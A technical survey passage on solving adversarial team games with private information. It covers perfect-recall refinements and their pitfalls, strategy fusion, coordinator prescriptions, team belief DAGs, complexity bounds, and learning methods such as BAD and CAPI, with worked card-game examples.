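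Suppose the refined team announced a random bit. The records then contain four equally common kinds of game, one for each combination of bit and message, and T2's guess is always right. On any one signal, a pair of deterministic plans can match only two of the four kinds. One pair sends the true bit and covers the games where *m* equals *b*, and another inverts the bit and covers the rest. Giving each pair a signal of weight 1/2 gives every record a probability of 1/2, which matches the data exactly, so the team recovers the shared coin and earns 0. Ignoring the signal would lower the probability to 1/4 and raise the loss to 1.39, so training favors using both signals.

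The outcome therefore depends on which equilibrium the first phase happens to find, and the refined payoffs don't favour either one. An entropy bonus like STAC's would push T1 towards the random message, but neural fictitious self-play, which worked best with SIMS, has no such bonus.

Random play is not always enough. In the card-naming game, if T1 says "yes" or "no" at random in the refined game, three signals can fit the records as well as possible, and the copying team wins 2/3 of the time, which is optimal. But if naming the king correctly pays 10 and naming the jack or queen correctly pays 1, the best plan separates the king from one other card and earns (10 + 1)/3, or about 3.67. The records don't change, because the refined T2 names every card correctly under either set of payoffs. Imitation treats all three cards alike, so the team names each correctly 2/3 of the time and earns (10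 + 1 + 1)/3 × 2/3, or about 2.67. The team would earn more, about 3.33, if T2 ignored T1 and always named the king.

| Game (average payoff) | Refined game | Best the real team can do | Copying a constant message | Copying a random message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card naming, each card pays 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Card naming, king pays 10 | 4 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Hidden message | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

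The imitation phase cannot correct the error with the king because it uses no payoffs. It can only imitate the refined T2, without accounting for which mistakes reduce the payoff most.

A similar problem arises in training robots and other single agents when a "teacher" policy has information that the "student" lacks. *RAIL* (2026) calls the resulting loss an irreducible imitation gap. According to the paper, the gap disappears if, given the student's observation, the rest of the teacher's observation has no effect on the teacher's action. SIMS meets this condition in the coordination game, because a pure plan for each signal fixes T1's move, so T2 gains nothing from seeing that move. In the card-naming game, the signal comes before the deal, so it cannot tell T2 which card T1 drew.

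*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives examples of learners that imitate players in a Nash equilibrium and match how often those players reach each situation and take each action, but are still highly exploitable. One cause is that expert play doesn't reach every state, so the demonstrations don't show what to do in the states it misses. This is another reason why a low loss in SIMS's second phase doesn't show that the team is close to an equilibrium.

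### Strategy fusion

In the refined card-naming game, T2 names the jack in one position and the queen in another, although the real T2 cannot tell the two positions apart. Researchers who work on game search call this error strategy fusion. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) states the rule that it breaks. If two histories *h* and *h′* belong to the same information set, a valid strategy must have the same action probabilities in both,

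π(· | h) = π(· | h′).

The paper illustrates this with a game in which the first player can leave and lose 0.6 on average, or stay and play a form of rock-paper-scissors. The second player doesn't see the first player's choice, so staying is worth 0. An algorithm that solves each position separately lets the second player answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It therefore estimates that staying is worth −1 and chooses to leave, losing 0.6 on average instead of 0.

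This error is common in perfect information Monte Carlo, which samples several deals that fit what the player has seen, searches each as if all cards were face up, and averages the results. *MAPLE* (2026) describes information set Monte Carlo tree search as a response. This search builds a single tree whose nodes are information sets, so the samples share statistics.

A shared tree is not enough for a team. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everybody's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes what happens when player A plans a move while B holds a playable red two. A sees that card, so every simulated game contains it. The simulated B can then collect the reward for playing it whether or not A gives a hint, so hints appear to have no value. T1's "yes" is worthless in the refined card-naming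 game for the same reason.

Strategy fusion is sometimes harmless. In the refined coordination game, T2 also chooses different actions in positions that the real T2 cannot tell apart: left after T1's left and right after T1's right. The real T2 can do the same by using the shared signal. The perfect-recall refinement always allows strategy fusion for the team, and A-loss recall is the condition under which a shared signal can reproduce it.

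A hand of four-card Kuhn poker shows the harmful kind. Player 1 is the opponent, and Players 2 and 3 are teammates. Player 1 bets, Player 2 folds, and Player 3 holds the king. Suppose Player 1 always bets the ace, bets the jack 40 per cent of the time as a bluff, and never bets the queen or king. Player 2 folds the jack and the queen, which is also the best reply in the refined game. If Player 3 folds, the team loses two chips. If Player 3 calls, the team wins two chips against the jack and loses three against the ace. Calling is therefore better than folding only if Player 3 wins more than one time in five.

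In the refined game, Player 3 knows which card Player 2 folded:

1. If it was the jack, Player 1 must have the ace, because a queen would not have bet. Player 3 folds.
2. If it was the queen, Player 1 has the ace or a bluffing jack. The jack has a probability of 0.4/1.4, or 29 per cent, so Player 3 calls.

The real Player 3 cannot distinguish these cases. Across both, the probability of a bluff is 0.4/2.4, or 17 per cent, so the best choice is to fold every time. But once SIMS has deleted Player 2's card from the records, the player with the king appears in them to call 58 per cent of the time. A copy of that player loses about 0.17 chips on average with each call, or about 0.1 chips each time this situation arises. In the refined game, the same situation is worth 0.25 chips more than folding.

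Player 2 could give Player 3 the missing information only by playing the jack and the queen differently. Against this opponent, calling with either card would lose the team more than it would gain from the information.

### Critics that receive every card

STAC doesn't train on the refined game. Its actors never see a partner's card, but its critic receives both teammates' private information. Whether this causes an error similar to strategy fusion depends on what else the critic receives.

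Suppose the critic in the card-naming game receives only the true card as input. After T1 draws the jack, the critic's estimate V(jack) is the same whether T1 says "yes" or "no". The actor-critic update δ is then the same for both answers, so it doesn't teach T1 to prefer the useful one. Amato makes the same point with the tiger problem, in which an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can first listen for it. A critic that already has the tiger's position as input gives no credit for listening.

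The critic avoids this error if it is given the history of observations and actions as well as the true state. In the card-naming game, V(jack, yes) would be 1 and V(jack, no) would be 0 under the plan described above, so δ would favour "yes". STAC's critic works in a game where the merged player has perfect recall, so the critic should have access to the team's past actions and avoid the problem.

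*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that centralised and decentralised critics give the same policy update on average, so centralised critics don't necessarily bias the learned policies, but they do make the updates noisier. When T2 hears "no" under the best card-naming plan, the card may be the queen or the king. A critic that has the card scores the name "queen" as 1 if the card is the queen and 0 if it is the king, while a critic limited to T2's information scores it as 1/2 in both cases. The averages agree, but the first critic's scores vary more. In the paper's experiments, decentralised critics were regularly more robust.

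*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this from the problem with critics that receive only the true state, which can add both bias and variance compared with history-based critics. According to the paper, researchers often overlook this theoretical problem because practical difficulties, such as learning a good representation of a long history, can hide it in benchmark results.

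STAC thus avoids the false payoffs of the refined game, but according to the 2021 paper, actor-critic methods of this kind don't produce policies that exploit the centralised knowledge. STAC's actors still have to find a convention such as "yes means jack" by trial and error.

### How much can perfect recall be worth?

Berker and colleagues measure the gain as the value of recall, which is the player's payoff in the coarsest perfect-recall refinement divided by the payoff in the original game, with all payoffs at least zero. In the card-naming game where every card pays 1, the value of recall is 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5. If T1 still looked at the card but had only one word to choose from, T2 would win one time in three and the value of recall would be 3.

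Three is also the most it could be. Berker and colleagues prove an upper bound for games without an opponent, as long as the player never passes through the same information set twice. A forgetful player can always choose one leaf *z* of the game tree in advance and take every action that leads there. The player reaches *z* with probability χ(z), the product of the chance probabilities on the way, and so earns at least χ(z)·u(z), where u(z) is the payoff at *z*. In the card-naming game, T2 can always name the jack and win at least a third of the time. From this they derive a limit that depends only on the chance moves:

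value of recall ≤ β,

where β is the largest branching factor of chance. For a single chance move, β is the number of outcomes. For chance moves that follow one another, the numbers multiply, so dealing one of four cards and then one of the remaining three gives 12. Their game in which the player has to copy a chance move twice but forgets it in between reaches the limit exactly, so no smaller bound based on β alone is possible.

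The bound is reassuring only in small games. A single bridge hand can be dealt in about 635 billion ways, so the bound for bridge is at least that large and almost useless to a designer. Computing the ratio is NP-hard, even for a single player. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy, so in general a designer can't efficiently work out in advance how much the refinement will overstate a team's payoff.

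For a team with an opponent, the ratio also combines two losses. Berker and colleagues link it to the price of uncorrelation, Celli and Gatti's measure of how much a team gains from communicating. Their original game allows only behavioural strategies, so the ratio includes the loss from having no shared draw. If we measure value by the share of games the team can be sure of winning, the ratio is 2 in both the hidden-message game (1/2 ÷ 1/4) and the balanced coordination game. A shared coin recovers the whole loss in those two games but none of it in the card-naming game.

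### A hidden number of moves

*A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani et al., 2022) lists three reasons why a merged player may forget, and private cards are only one of them. If the player forgets only a teammate's hidden action, refining the game is safe because the teammates share a plan. If chance or the opponent has given one teammate private information, as in poker, refining is not safe. The third reason is that T2 may not know how many times T1 has moved.

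For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an alarm rings in T1's room. If it rings, T1 must press a button to silence it, and otherwise T1 does nothing. T2, who can't hear the alarm, has to say whether it rang. The merged player has moved either once or not at all, so its sequences differ in length. The refinement separates these positions, so T2 always wins in the refined game, but the real T2 can win only half the time. T1 never has a choice to make, so the team can't plan a signal to T2.

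Carminati and colleagues deal with this by requiring public turn-taking, which means everybody always knows who has moved and in what order. They prove that adding dummy moves with only one option converts any timeable game to this form. A game is timeable if every position can be given a time label that rises along each path and is the same throughout each information set. The converted game's size is at most proportional to the number of players times the square of the number of positions in the original. In the alarm example, T1 would make a dummy move whenever the alarm stayed silent. T2 would then always know that T1 had moved once, leaving only the ordinary problem that T1 has private information about whether the alarm rang.

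### Does the refinement apply to poker?

*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* rules out extending SIMS to games such as poker. Cacciamani and colleagues, however, expect records from the refined game to be useful even without A-loss recall, because these records are meaningful examples of coordinated play, which they consider essential for learning strong strategies.

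*Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*, a later paper co-written by three of the four SIMS authors (Federico Cacciamani, Marco Ciccone and Nicola Gatti), takes a stricter line. It states that SIMS can handle hidden teammate actions but fails with hidden game structure and private information. The published version, the 2022 paper by Carminati and colleagues, makes the milder claim that STAC and SIMS have theoretical guarantees only if teammates observe the same moves by other players, including chance.

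Part of the disagreement is about what "applicable" means. Every game has a perfect-recall refinement, which Berker and colleagues show is easy to compute, so a programmer can run the first phase of SIMS on poker. But an equilibrium found this way is not guaranteed to correspond to a TMECor of the real game.

The small games above give mixed results. In the hidden-message game with random messages, records from the refined game led to the best possible strategy, so they can be useful even when players have private information. But when the king paid 10, the copied strategy earned less than ignoring the partner would have, and in the Kuhn example it did worse than always folding. The SIMS experiments had no private cards, so they can't show which outcome is more common in practice. Without A-loss recall, the records are at best a starting point for further training on the real game's payoffs,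 and SIMS doesn't include that training.

The refined game can still provide an upper limit on what the real team can earn, and linear programming can find that limit efficiently. The limit is exact in the hidden-message game but 26 times too high in the 52-card version of card naming.

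## Can the team have perfect recall without sharing its cards?

The perfect-recall refinement gives the merged player perfect recall by showing T2 what T1 saw, but in a card game this reveals T1's private card to T2. An imaginary player called the *coordinator* also has perfect recall, because it never sees the private cards and so can't forget them. It knows only what the whole team knows, such as the bets and the instructions it has already given. Because it can't see the acting member's card, it issues a *prescription*, a list with one action for each private state the member might be in. The member then takes the action listed for the card they hold.

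Carminati and colleagues trace this approach to Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013), who developed it for decentralised control, where several controllers with different information steer one system towards a common goal, with no opponent. In their 2022 paper, Carminati and colleagues extended the approach to teams that face an opponent.

### Eight prescriptions for three cards

In the card-naming game, T1 can say "yes" or "no" with each of the three cards, so the coordinator can give T1 any of 2³ = 8 prescriptions. One of them is to say "yes" with the jack and "no" with the queen or king.

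After T1 answers, the coordinator updates its *belief*, the set of positions still possible given the answer and the prescription that produced it. Under this prescription, "yes" leaves only the jack, and "no" leaves the queen and the king. The coordinator then tells T2 which card to name. T2 is always right after "yes" and right half the time after "no", so the team wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

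| Prescription for T1 | Number of these | Belief after T1 speaks | Team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer with every card | 2 | All three cards | 1/3 |
| One answer for one card, the other answer for the other two | 6 | One card or two cards, depending on the answer | 2/3 |

The coordinator's game therefore has a value of 2/3, the same as the real game, while the refined game has a value of 1. The coordinator's best prescription also depends on the payoffs. When naming the king earns ten times the reward of naming another card, the best prescription separates the king from the other two, which a team that copies play from the refined game has no reason to do.

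The coordinator needs prescriptions here because they let the answer depend on the card without revealing the card to the coordinator. Suppose a coordinator with perfect recall had to choose "yes" or "no" itself. If it knew the card when it chose, it would still know the card on T2's turn, and the team would always win. If it didn't know the card, its answer could not depend on the card, and the team would win one time in three.

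The coordinator can also hide a message. In the hidden-message game, T1 has four prescriptions: always announce 0, always announce 1, announce the true bit, or announce its opposite. The coordinator picks one of the last two at random, and this choice replaces the secret coin. It remembers which one it picked, so it can decode the announcement and tell T2 the right answer. The opponent hears the same announcement but learns nothing from it. The team earns 0 on average, which is the best it can do.

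### How the members run the coordinator in their heads

No coordinator sits at the table, so the members have to simulate one. Before the game, they draw a complete plan for the coordinator, which fixes a prescription for every belief that can arise. Then they play as follows:

1. Each member starts with the same belief, in which every deal is possible.
2. Each member looks up the plan's prescription for the current belief.
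3. The acting member plays the entry for their own card.
4. The others see the action and rule out every position where the prescription would have led to a different one. This gives the next belief, and the members return to step 2.

The members need no messages during play because each step uses only the plan and the public actions. They must settle all random choices in advance, though, because picking prescriptions by tossing private coins would leave them with different beliefs.

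In four-card Kuhn poker, suppose Player 1, the opponent, checks. Under the plan, Player 2 bets with the jack or ace and checks with the queen or king. When Player 2 checks, 12 of the 24 possible deals remain. If Player 3 holds the king, Player 3 knows that Player 2 has the queen, but the coordinator does not. The coordinator can still allow for this when it writes the prescription, because the entry for the king applies only when Player 3 holds the king.

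### Is the coordinator's game the same game?

In 2022, Carminati and colleagues called the converted game the *team-public-information game*. They proved that each of its Nash equilibria corresponds to a TMECor of the original game, and vice versa. Against a single opponent, the converted game has two players with perfect recall, so standard algorithms apply.

Besides public turn-taking, their construction assumes that teammates see each other's actions. They say any game can be put into this form by making the teammates' actions visible. This is harmless if T2 could have worked out the action from the agreed plan, but not if the action depends on a card T2 can't see. In the card-naming game, the team would win one time in three if T2 could not hear T1's answer, and making the answer audible would raise this to two in three. The 2022 equivalence therefore holds for poker betting, where every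 action is public, but not for every game with hidden team actions.

The *belief game* from the 2026 paper by Carminati and colleagues avoids this problem. It links two positions at the same depth if they, or later positions reached from them, lie in the same information set of the team. A belief is a linked cluster of positions that the team's plan can still reach. The coordinator can tell two clusters apart only if no team member will confuse them later. If T2 can't hear T1's answer, all the positions stay linked, and the coordinator doesn't learn the answer either.

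Carminati and colleagues prove that the two games have matching plans, after removing duplicates, and that matching plans earn the same payoffs:

1. Any joint plan of the real team gives a plan for the coordinator. At each belief, the coordinator prescribes the actions that the joint plan would take there, so both plans lead to the same leaves.
2. Two different joint plans lead to different sets of leaves, so they give different coordinator plans.
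3. Conversely, any coordinator plan gives a joint plan, provided that the coordinator never gives two conflicting orders for the same information set. It can't, because when one plan can lead to two different beliefs, those beliefs split at some earlier observation. By construction, no later information set contains positions from both.

Every strategy, not just those in equilibrium, guarantees the same payoff in both games, so its exploitability is also the same. The proof covers two opposing teams, each with its own coordinator. It requires only that the original game is timeable, which here means that all positions in an information set lie at the same depth of the tree.

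### Merging repeated beliefs

The drawback of this method is the number of prescriptions. In Texas hold'em, a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, so even if the only choices are folding and calling, there are 2¹³²⁶ prescriptions, or about 10³⁹⁹. The belief game also contains a separate copy of a position for every sequence of prescriptions that leads to it, although only the current belief affects what can happen next.

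Suppose T1 answers "yes" or "no" twice before T2 names the card. The coordinator can have T1 first say "no" unless the card is the jack, then say "no" again only if it is the king. Or it can have T1 say "no" the first time only if the card is the king, and then repeat it. Two "no" answers leave only the king under either plan, but the belief game treats the two cases as different situations because the coordinator's past prescriptions differ. The game has 76 situations in which T2 may have to name a card, but only 28 different beliefs.

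The *team belief DAG* uses one decision point for each belief. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows with no loops, in which several paths can lead to the same point. The total probability of reaching a belief along all paths must equal the total probability of the prescriptions chosen there. Carminati and colleagues build the DAG from the original game without writing out the belief game.

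The DAG also saves space by taking the current plan into account. In the 2022 version, the coordinator separates positions only if they would be publicly different under every plan. In the DAG, it also separates positions if the current plan rules out everything that linked them. In a family of games designed to show the difference, one game needed about 1,000 edges (arrows) with the DAG's rule and 30 million with the 2022 rule.

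### How fast the representation grows

The number of edges in one side's DAG is at most

|H| · (b + 1)^(k+1),

where |H| is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of actions at any position, and k is the *information complexity*. To find k, take a group of positions that the team's public information cannot separate. For each position, list the latest information set of every team member who has acted on the way there or is about to act. Then k is the largest number of different information sets that any group produces. Earlier information sets don't count because members remember their own pasts. If teammates all have the same information, k is 1. In Kuhn poker with two teammates, k is twice the number of cards. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, it is at most 2 × 1,326 = 2,652.

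The formula comes from counting what a plan can do in one group of positions. For each of the k information sets, the plan either never reaches it or picks one of at most b actions there, which gives at most (b + 1)^k combinations. Each combination determines which positions in the group the plan reaches and what the team does there. The edges leaving these positions add at most another factor of b + 1 per position. Summing over all the groups gives the factor |H|.

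Carminati and colleagues measured the growth in three-player Kuhn poker, with two teammates against one opponent:

| Cards | Positions in the original game | k | Positions in the belief game | Edges in the team's DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151 | 6 | 2,119 | 918 |
| 4 | 601 | 8 | 45,049 | 6,711 |
| 6 | 3,001 | 12 | 6,768,601 | 336,944 |
| 8 | 8,401 | 16 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 |
| 12 | 33,001 | 24 | No result | No result |

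The DAG is much smaller than the formula's upper bound. With two betting actions and three cards, it has 918 edges, while the bound is about 330,000. But it grows nearly as fast as the bound. Each extra card raises k by two, which multiplies (b + 1)^k by nine, and in the table each extra card multiplies the edges by about seven. At that rate, the 12-card game would have roughly 30 billion edges, far too many for the 60 gigabytes of memory in the experiment.

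Carminati and colleagues solve the DAG with a variant of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). At every decision point, this algorithm keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using, and it shifts towards actions with high totals. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. For the coordinator's game, the error after T rounds is at most proportional to

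|H| · √(k · log b / T).

The number of rounds needed therefore grows only in proportion to k, but the computation in each round depends on the number of edges and can grow exponentially.

This explains why the DAG's performance varied so much between card games. On eight-card Kuhn poker, building the DAG took 66 seconds and solving it took another 32, whereas column generation took a third of a second. On 12-card Leduc poker, the DAG took under two seconds in total, whereas column generation took six minutes. The Leduc tree is nearly five times as large, but its k is 8, compared with 16 in eight-card Kuhn.

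Carminati and colleagues show that the DAG's size stays polynomial in any game where teammates forget only their own actions (A-loss recall), including the coordination and patrolling games used to test SIMS. Cacciamani and colleagues' polynomial-time result therefore still holds for a method based on prescriptions in the games where the refinement is safe.

Column generation keeps only a short list of plans, so it can handle large k, whereas the DAG handles deep games better. Carminati and colleagues list combining the two as future work, although Zhang, An and Zeng had already proposed a combination in *DAG-Based Column Generation for Adversarial Team Games* (2024).

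### Why some blow-up is unavoidable

An exponential cost in the worst case is not a flaw of this particular construction. The game built from a logical formula has already shown that finding the team's best strategy is NP-hard even without an opponent. A second proof from Carminati and colleagues uses the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains c points that are all directly connected to each other. For any network, they construct a game for two teammates:

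1. Chance draws two numbers between 1 and c, independently. T1 sees only one of them and T2 sees only the other.
2. Each teammate names a point in the network without hearing the other's choice.
3. If their numbers are equal, they win if they named the same point. If their numbers differ, they win if the two points are directly connected.

If the network has a clique of size c, the teammates can number its points in advance and each name the point matching the number they see, so they always win. Conversely, if a plan always wins, the teammates must name the same point whenever they see the same number, so they share a single numbering. Any two points with different numbers must be connected, so the c points form a clique. An efficient way to find the team's best payoff would therefore solve the clique problem, which is NP-hard. The game is small, with c² draws and at most one pair of named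 points for each pair of points in the network.

The same game shows that the bound has to depend on b as well as k. Its information complexity is at most 2c, however large the network, because each teammate has only c information sets. An algorithm with running time exponential only in k and polynomial in the size of the game would therefore solve the clique problem faster than researchers believe possible. The dependence on b disappears if the merged player remembers every action it has taken and when it took it, as in poker, where all bets are public. A designer can then split each choice into a series of yes-or-no questions, which reduces the computation per round to about 3^k · |H| · log|A|, where |A| is the number of different actions in the game. If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical formulas holds, no algorithm can avoid an exponential dependence on k.

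Deciding whether a team can guarantee a given payoff against a single opponent is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Here, a solution is a short list of joint plans with their probabilities, and checking it means calculating the opponent's best reply.

If the opponent is also a team, calculating its best reply is NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues prove that, when teammates share a random draw, the two-team problem is complete for a class called Δ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems that an efficient algorithm could solve if it could call a second program that instantly solved any problem in NP. Here, the algorithm picks a strategy for one team, uses the second program to find the other team's best joint plan against it, uses that plan to improve the strategy, and repeats. Without a shared draw, the problem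 is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder still. A shared draw therefore appears to make the problem easier to solve as well as raising the team's payoff.

### A much smaller tree

*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* appears to avoid the exponential growth. Its coordinator chooses ordinary actions instead of prescriptions. To build the *private information pre-branch* structure, the algorithm adds a dummy player's move before each team member's turn, with one branch for each piece of private information the teammates might have. It then copies the member's decision below every branch.

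Suppose two teammates act in a row, with n possible cards and *a* actions each. The pre-branch tree then grows by a factor of about ((n − 1)·a)², while a tree with prescriptions can grow by a factor of (aⁿ)². With 52 cards and two actions, the factors are about 10,000 and 2 × 10³¹. In six-card Kuhn poker, the pre-branch tree had 23,161 positions and the tree with prescriptions had 34 million.

According to the abstract of the version published in 2025, the transformed game has equivalent equilibria and the method was 183 to 694 times faster than the earlier one. The transformation's stated aim is to allow the use of solvers that need perfect recall and were designed for ordinary two-player zero-sum games. But a transformation can't in general produce a small game with equivalent equilibria and perfect recall unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm.

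The game built from a logical formula shows why. The pre-branch method assumes team actions are public, so suppose T2, who has to guess the variable from the clause, also sees whether T1 set that variable to true or false. The problem is still NP-hard for formulas in which each clause contains only plain variables or only negated ones. In such a clause, T1's setting tells T2 only whether the variable makes the clause true, and if it doesn't, the team has already lost.

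With *m* clauses and *n* variables, the pre-branch tree for this game has at most about 18·m·(m + n)² leaves. If the pre-branch game had perfect recall and the same value as the original, linear programming would find that value in polynomial time. The value would determine whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. So unless P = NP, either the pre-branch game has a different value or its coordinator lacks perfect recall.

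### What the coordinator knows in the pre-branch tree

Which of these goes wrong depends on the coordinator's information sets, which the paper describes inconsistently. The card-naming game shows what each description implies. The dummy player's branches don't affect the payoffs, because the algorithm copies the payoffs from the original position.

In one passage, coordinator positions are in the same information set if they share a dummy node. When T2's turn comes, the positions with the jack and the queen have different dummy nodes. If each set contains only positions that share a dummy node, the coordinator knows the card and always wins, as in the perfect-recall refinement.

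The paper also divides the coordinator's information sets by public state, which is what the whole team has seen. If each public state is one information set, the coordinator can't tell T1's three cards apart when it chooses "yes" or "no". It has to give the same answer for all three, so T2 learns nothing about T1's card.

The proof of equivalence matches the coordinator's choice in each information set with the acting member's choice in the corresponding one, so the coordinator knows the acting member's card. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) state directly in *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm*, an earlier preprint on the same method, that the coordinator knows the current member's private information but not the other members'. The coordinator therefore knows T1's card when it answers for T1 but has forgotten it when it names a card for T2.

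| What the coordinator can't tell apart | Value of the card-naming game | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only copies below the same dummy node | 1 | Yes |
| All positions with the same public actions | 1/3 | Yes |
| Positions that the acting member can't tell apart | 2/3, the correct value | No |

Only the rule used in the equivalence proof gives the right value, and it brings back the merged player that prescriptions were meant to replace. The equivalence theorem can hold under this rule if the coordinator randomly picks a complete plan before play. But the experiments use CFR+, a faster version of CFR that relies on perfect recall and randomises separately at each information set. In the hidden-message game, no strategy that randomises this way can guarantee the team more than −1/2, although the team can guarantee 0 by using a shared coin.

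The reported speed-ups don't resolve this. The factor of 694 is the experiment's 100,000-second limit divided by the 144 seconds the pre-branch method took on six-card Kuhn poker. The table lists the baseline only as taking more than 27 hours, so its actual finishing time is unknown. The researchers wrote the baseline program themselves because the original code was not public. The baseline's tree for four-card Kuhn poker had 1.3 million positions, compared with 45,049 in the later belief game for a version of the same size.

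In three-card Kuhn poker, the pre-branch method finished 183 times faster than the baseline, but each round was only 3.4 times faster. The pre-branch method took 1,740 seconds to run 20,000 rounds, and the baseline took 5,878. If all rounds took equally long, the pre-branch method stopped after about 9 rounds and the baseline after about 470, so the smaller tree accounts for only a small part of the speed-up. Equivalent games can need different numbers of rounds, but such a large difference could also mean that the two programs were solving different games.

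The strategies found for Kuhn and Leduc poker may still be good. The paper plots falling exploitability, but it doesn't specify whether the opponent's best reply comes from the original game or the transformed one. It also reports no game values to compare with known ones, such as the team's loss of 0.042 chips a hand in four-card Kuhn poker when the third player is the opponent. The paper doesn't compare the method with the team belief DAG either, whose equivalence proof doesn't have this problem. Carminati and colleagues took about 1.2 seconds to build and solve the DAG for six-card Kuhn poker, though on a different computer and with the opponent in a different seat.

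## Which learning methods do without the refinement, and how far do they get?

The coordinator's game gives a team with private cards the right value, but an exact solver has to store the coordinator's prescriptions. Carminati and colleagues ran out of memory on Kuhn poker with 12 cards. A neural network can instead produce the part of a prescription that a player needs when acting. Researchers first tried this in games without an opponent, where the only difficulty is that teammates know different things.

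### How a network chooses among too many prescriptions

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced the Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. BAD is a coordinator built from a neural network. The network receives the public state, the current belief and one private observation, and returns a probability for each action. Feeding in every possible private observation would give a table with one row per observation, and drawing an action from each row would give a complete prescription. The probability of a prescription Γ given the belief b is therefore a product,

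P(Γ | b) = Π_s π(Γ(s) | b, s),

where s runs over the acting member's private states and Γ(s) is the action that Γ lists for s.

In the card-naming game the table has three rows, one for each card. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the jack and 0.2 with the queen or the king. The prescription "yes with the jack, no otherwise" then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent. These three probabilities define a distribution over all eight prescriptions.

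Teammates can interpret an action only if they know which prescription produced it. In BAD, they share random seeds before the game and run the same network, so they all draw the same prescription without sending a message. Drawing prescriptions at random also lets the team explore while keeping its actions interpretable. An ordinary policy network explores by varying its actions, but a partner can interpret an action only if the rule behind it is fixed. BAD instead varies the prescription from one game to the next, and each prescription is a fixed rule.

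After an action, the members update the belief by sampling possible hands from it, running the network with the shared seed on each hand, and discarding the hands that would have led to a different action. They never need the table's rows for hands they didn't sample.

### What BAD did in Hanabi

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team builds one ascending pile per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight hint tokens to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. The third wrongly played card ends the game.

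There are about 6.2 × 10¹³ ways to deal the two hands, so BAD cannot keep an exact belief. It keeps a separate probability distribution for each of the ten card positions, 260 numbers in all, and treats the positions as nearly independent. Foerster and colleagues then adjust these distributions repeatedly to better match the number of copies of each card. Each update used 3,000 sampled hands in training and 20,000 in the final test.

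| Player | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| FireFlower, a hand-written program | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network with basic card counting | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent network with more consistent card counting | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

Each learned player's score comes from 100,000 games. BAD's score falls to 23.92 under a strict reading of the rules, which gives a team no points if it makes a third mistake, but BAD did not train under that rule.

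BAD also found conventions. When one player hinted "red" or "yellow", the partner played their newest card more than 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the colour mattered. About 40 per cent of what players knew about their own cards came from conventions rather than from card counting or the literal content of hints. The refined game shows players the hidden cards, but BAD doesn't, so conventions earn points and training can find them.

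Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis showed that a coordinator with exact beliefs and free choice among all prescriptions can find the best joint plan. BAD approximates both the beliefs and the choice of prescriptions, so that guarantee doesn't apply to it. Exploitability doesn't apply either, because Hanabi has no opponent, and the natural replacement, the distance from the best possible joint plan, is unknown. The best known score for players who cheat by looking at their own cards is about 24.9, which gives a rough upper bound on the score.

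### Searching before choosing

The approximations can matter even in tiny games. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, report that BAD fails to solve one of six games small enough for a computer to try every joint plan. None of the five standard multi-agent learning methods they ran on the same games solved more than four, while ordinary Q-learning in the coordinator's game solved all six.

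For larger games they propose cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI). It keeps BAD's table but computes exact beliefs, and it checks several prescriptions before committing to one:

1. The policy network turns the belief into a table of action probabilities.
2. CAPI takes K prescriptions from the table, either at random or by picking the K most likely.
3. For each one, it computes the expected immediate reward and every belief that could follow, with its probability. A value network scores those beliefs.
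4. It plays the prescription with the highest total, apart from occasional random choices.
5. It trains the policy network towards the winning prescription and the value network towards its score.

Suppose the table in the card-naming game starts at 50 per cent everywhere and K is 4. Two of the eight prescriptions give the same answer for every card, so T2 learns nothing from them. The chance that all four samples are one of these two is (1/4)⁴, or 0.4 per cent. Otherwise CAPI plays a good convention on the first try and reinforces it. A policy-gradient learner would have to change T1's answers and T2's interpretation together.

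Sokota and colleagues tested CAPI on Trade Comm, a game that is almost entirely about private information. Two players each receive one of 12 items, and each says one of 12 words aloud. Each then privately requests one of 144 trades. They score 1 if both request the correct swap and 0 otherwise. The first speaker alone has 12¹², or about 9 trillion, prescriptions, while CAPI's table for that decision has 144 entries. Only about one prescription in 19,000 assigns a different word to each item.

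CAPI found an optimal plan in 30 of 32 runs. None of the five baselines found one, even with up to 100 million games. CAPI needed 2,000 episodes, but each one plays out every possible outcome of every decision, so the two counts aren't comparable.

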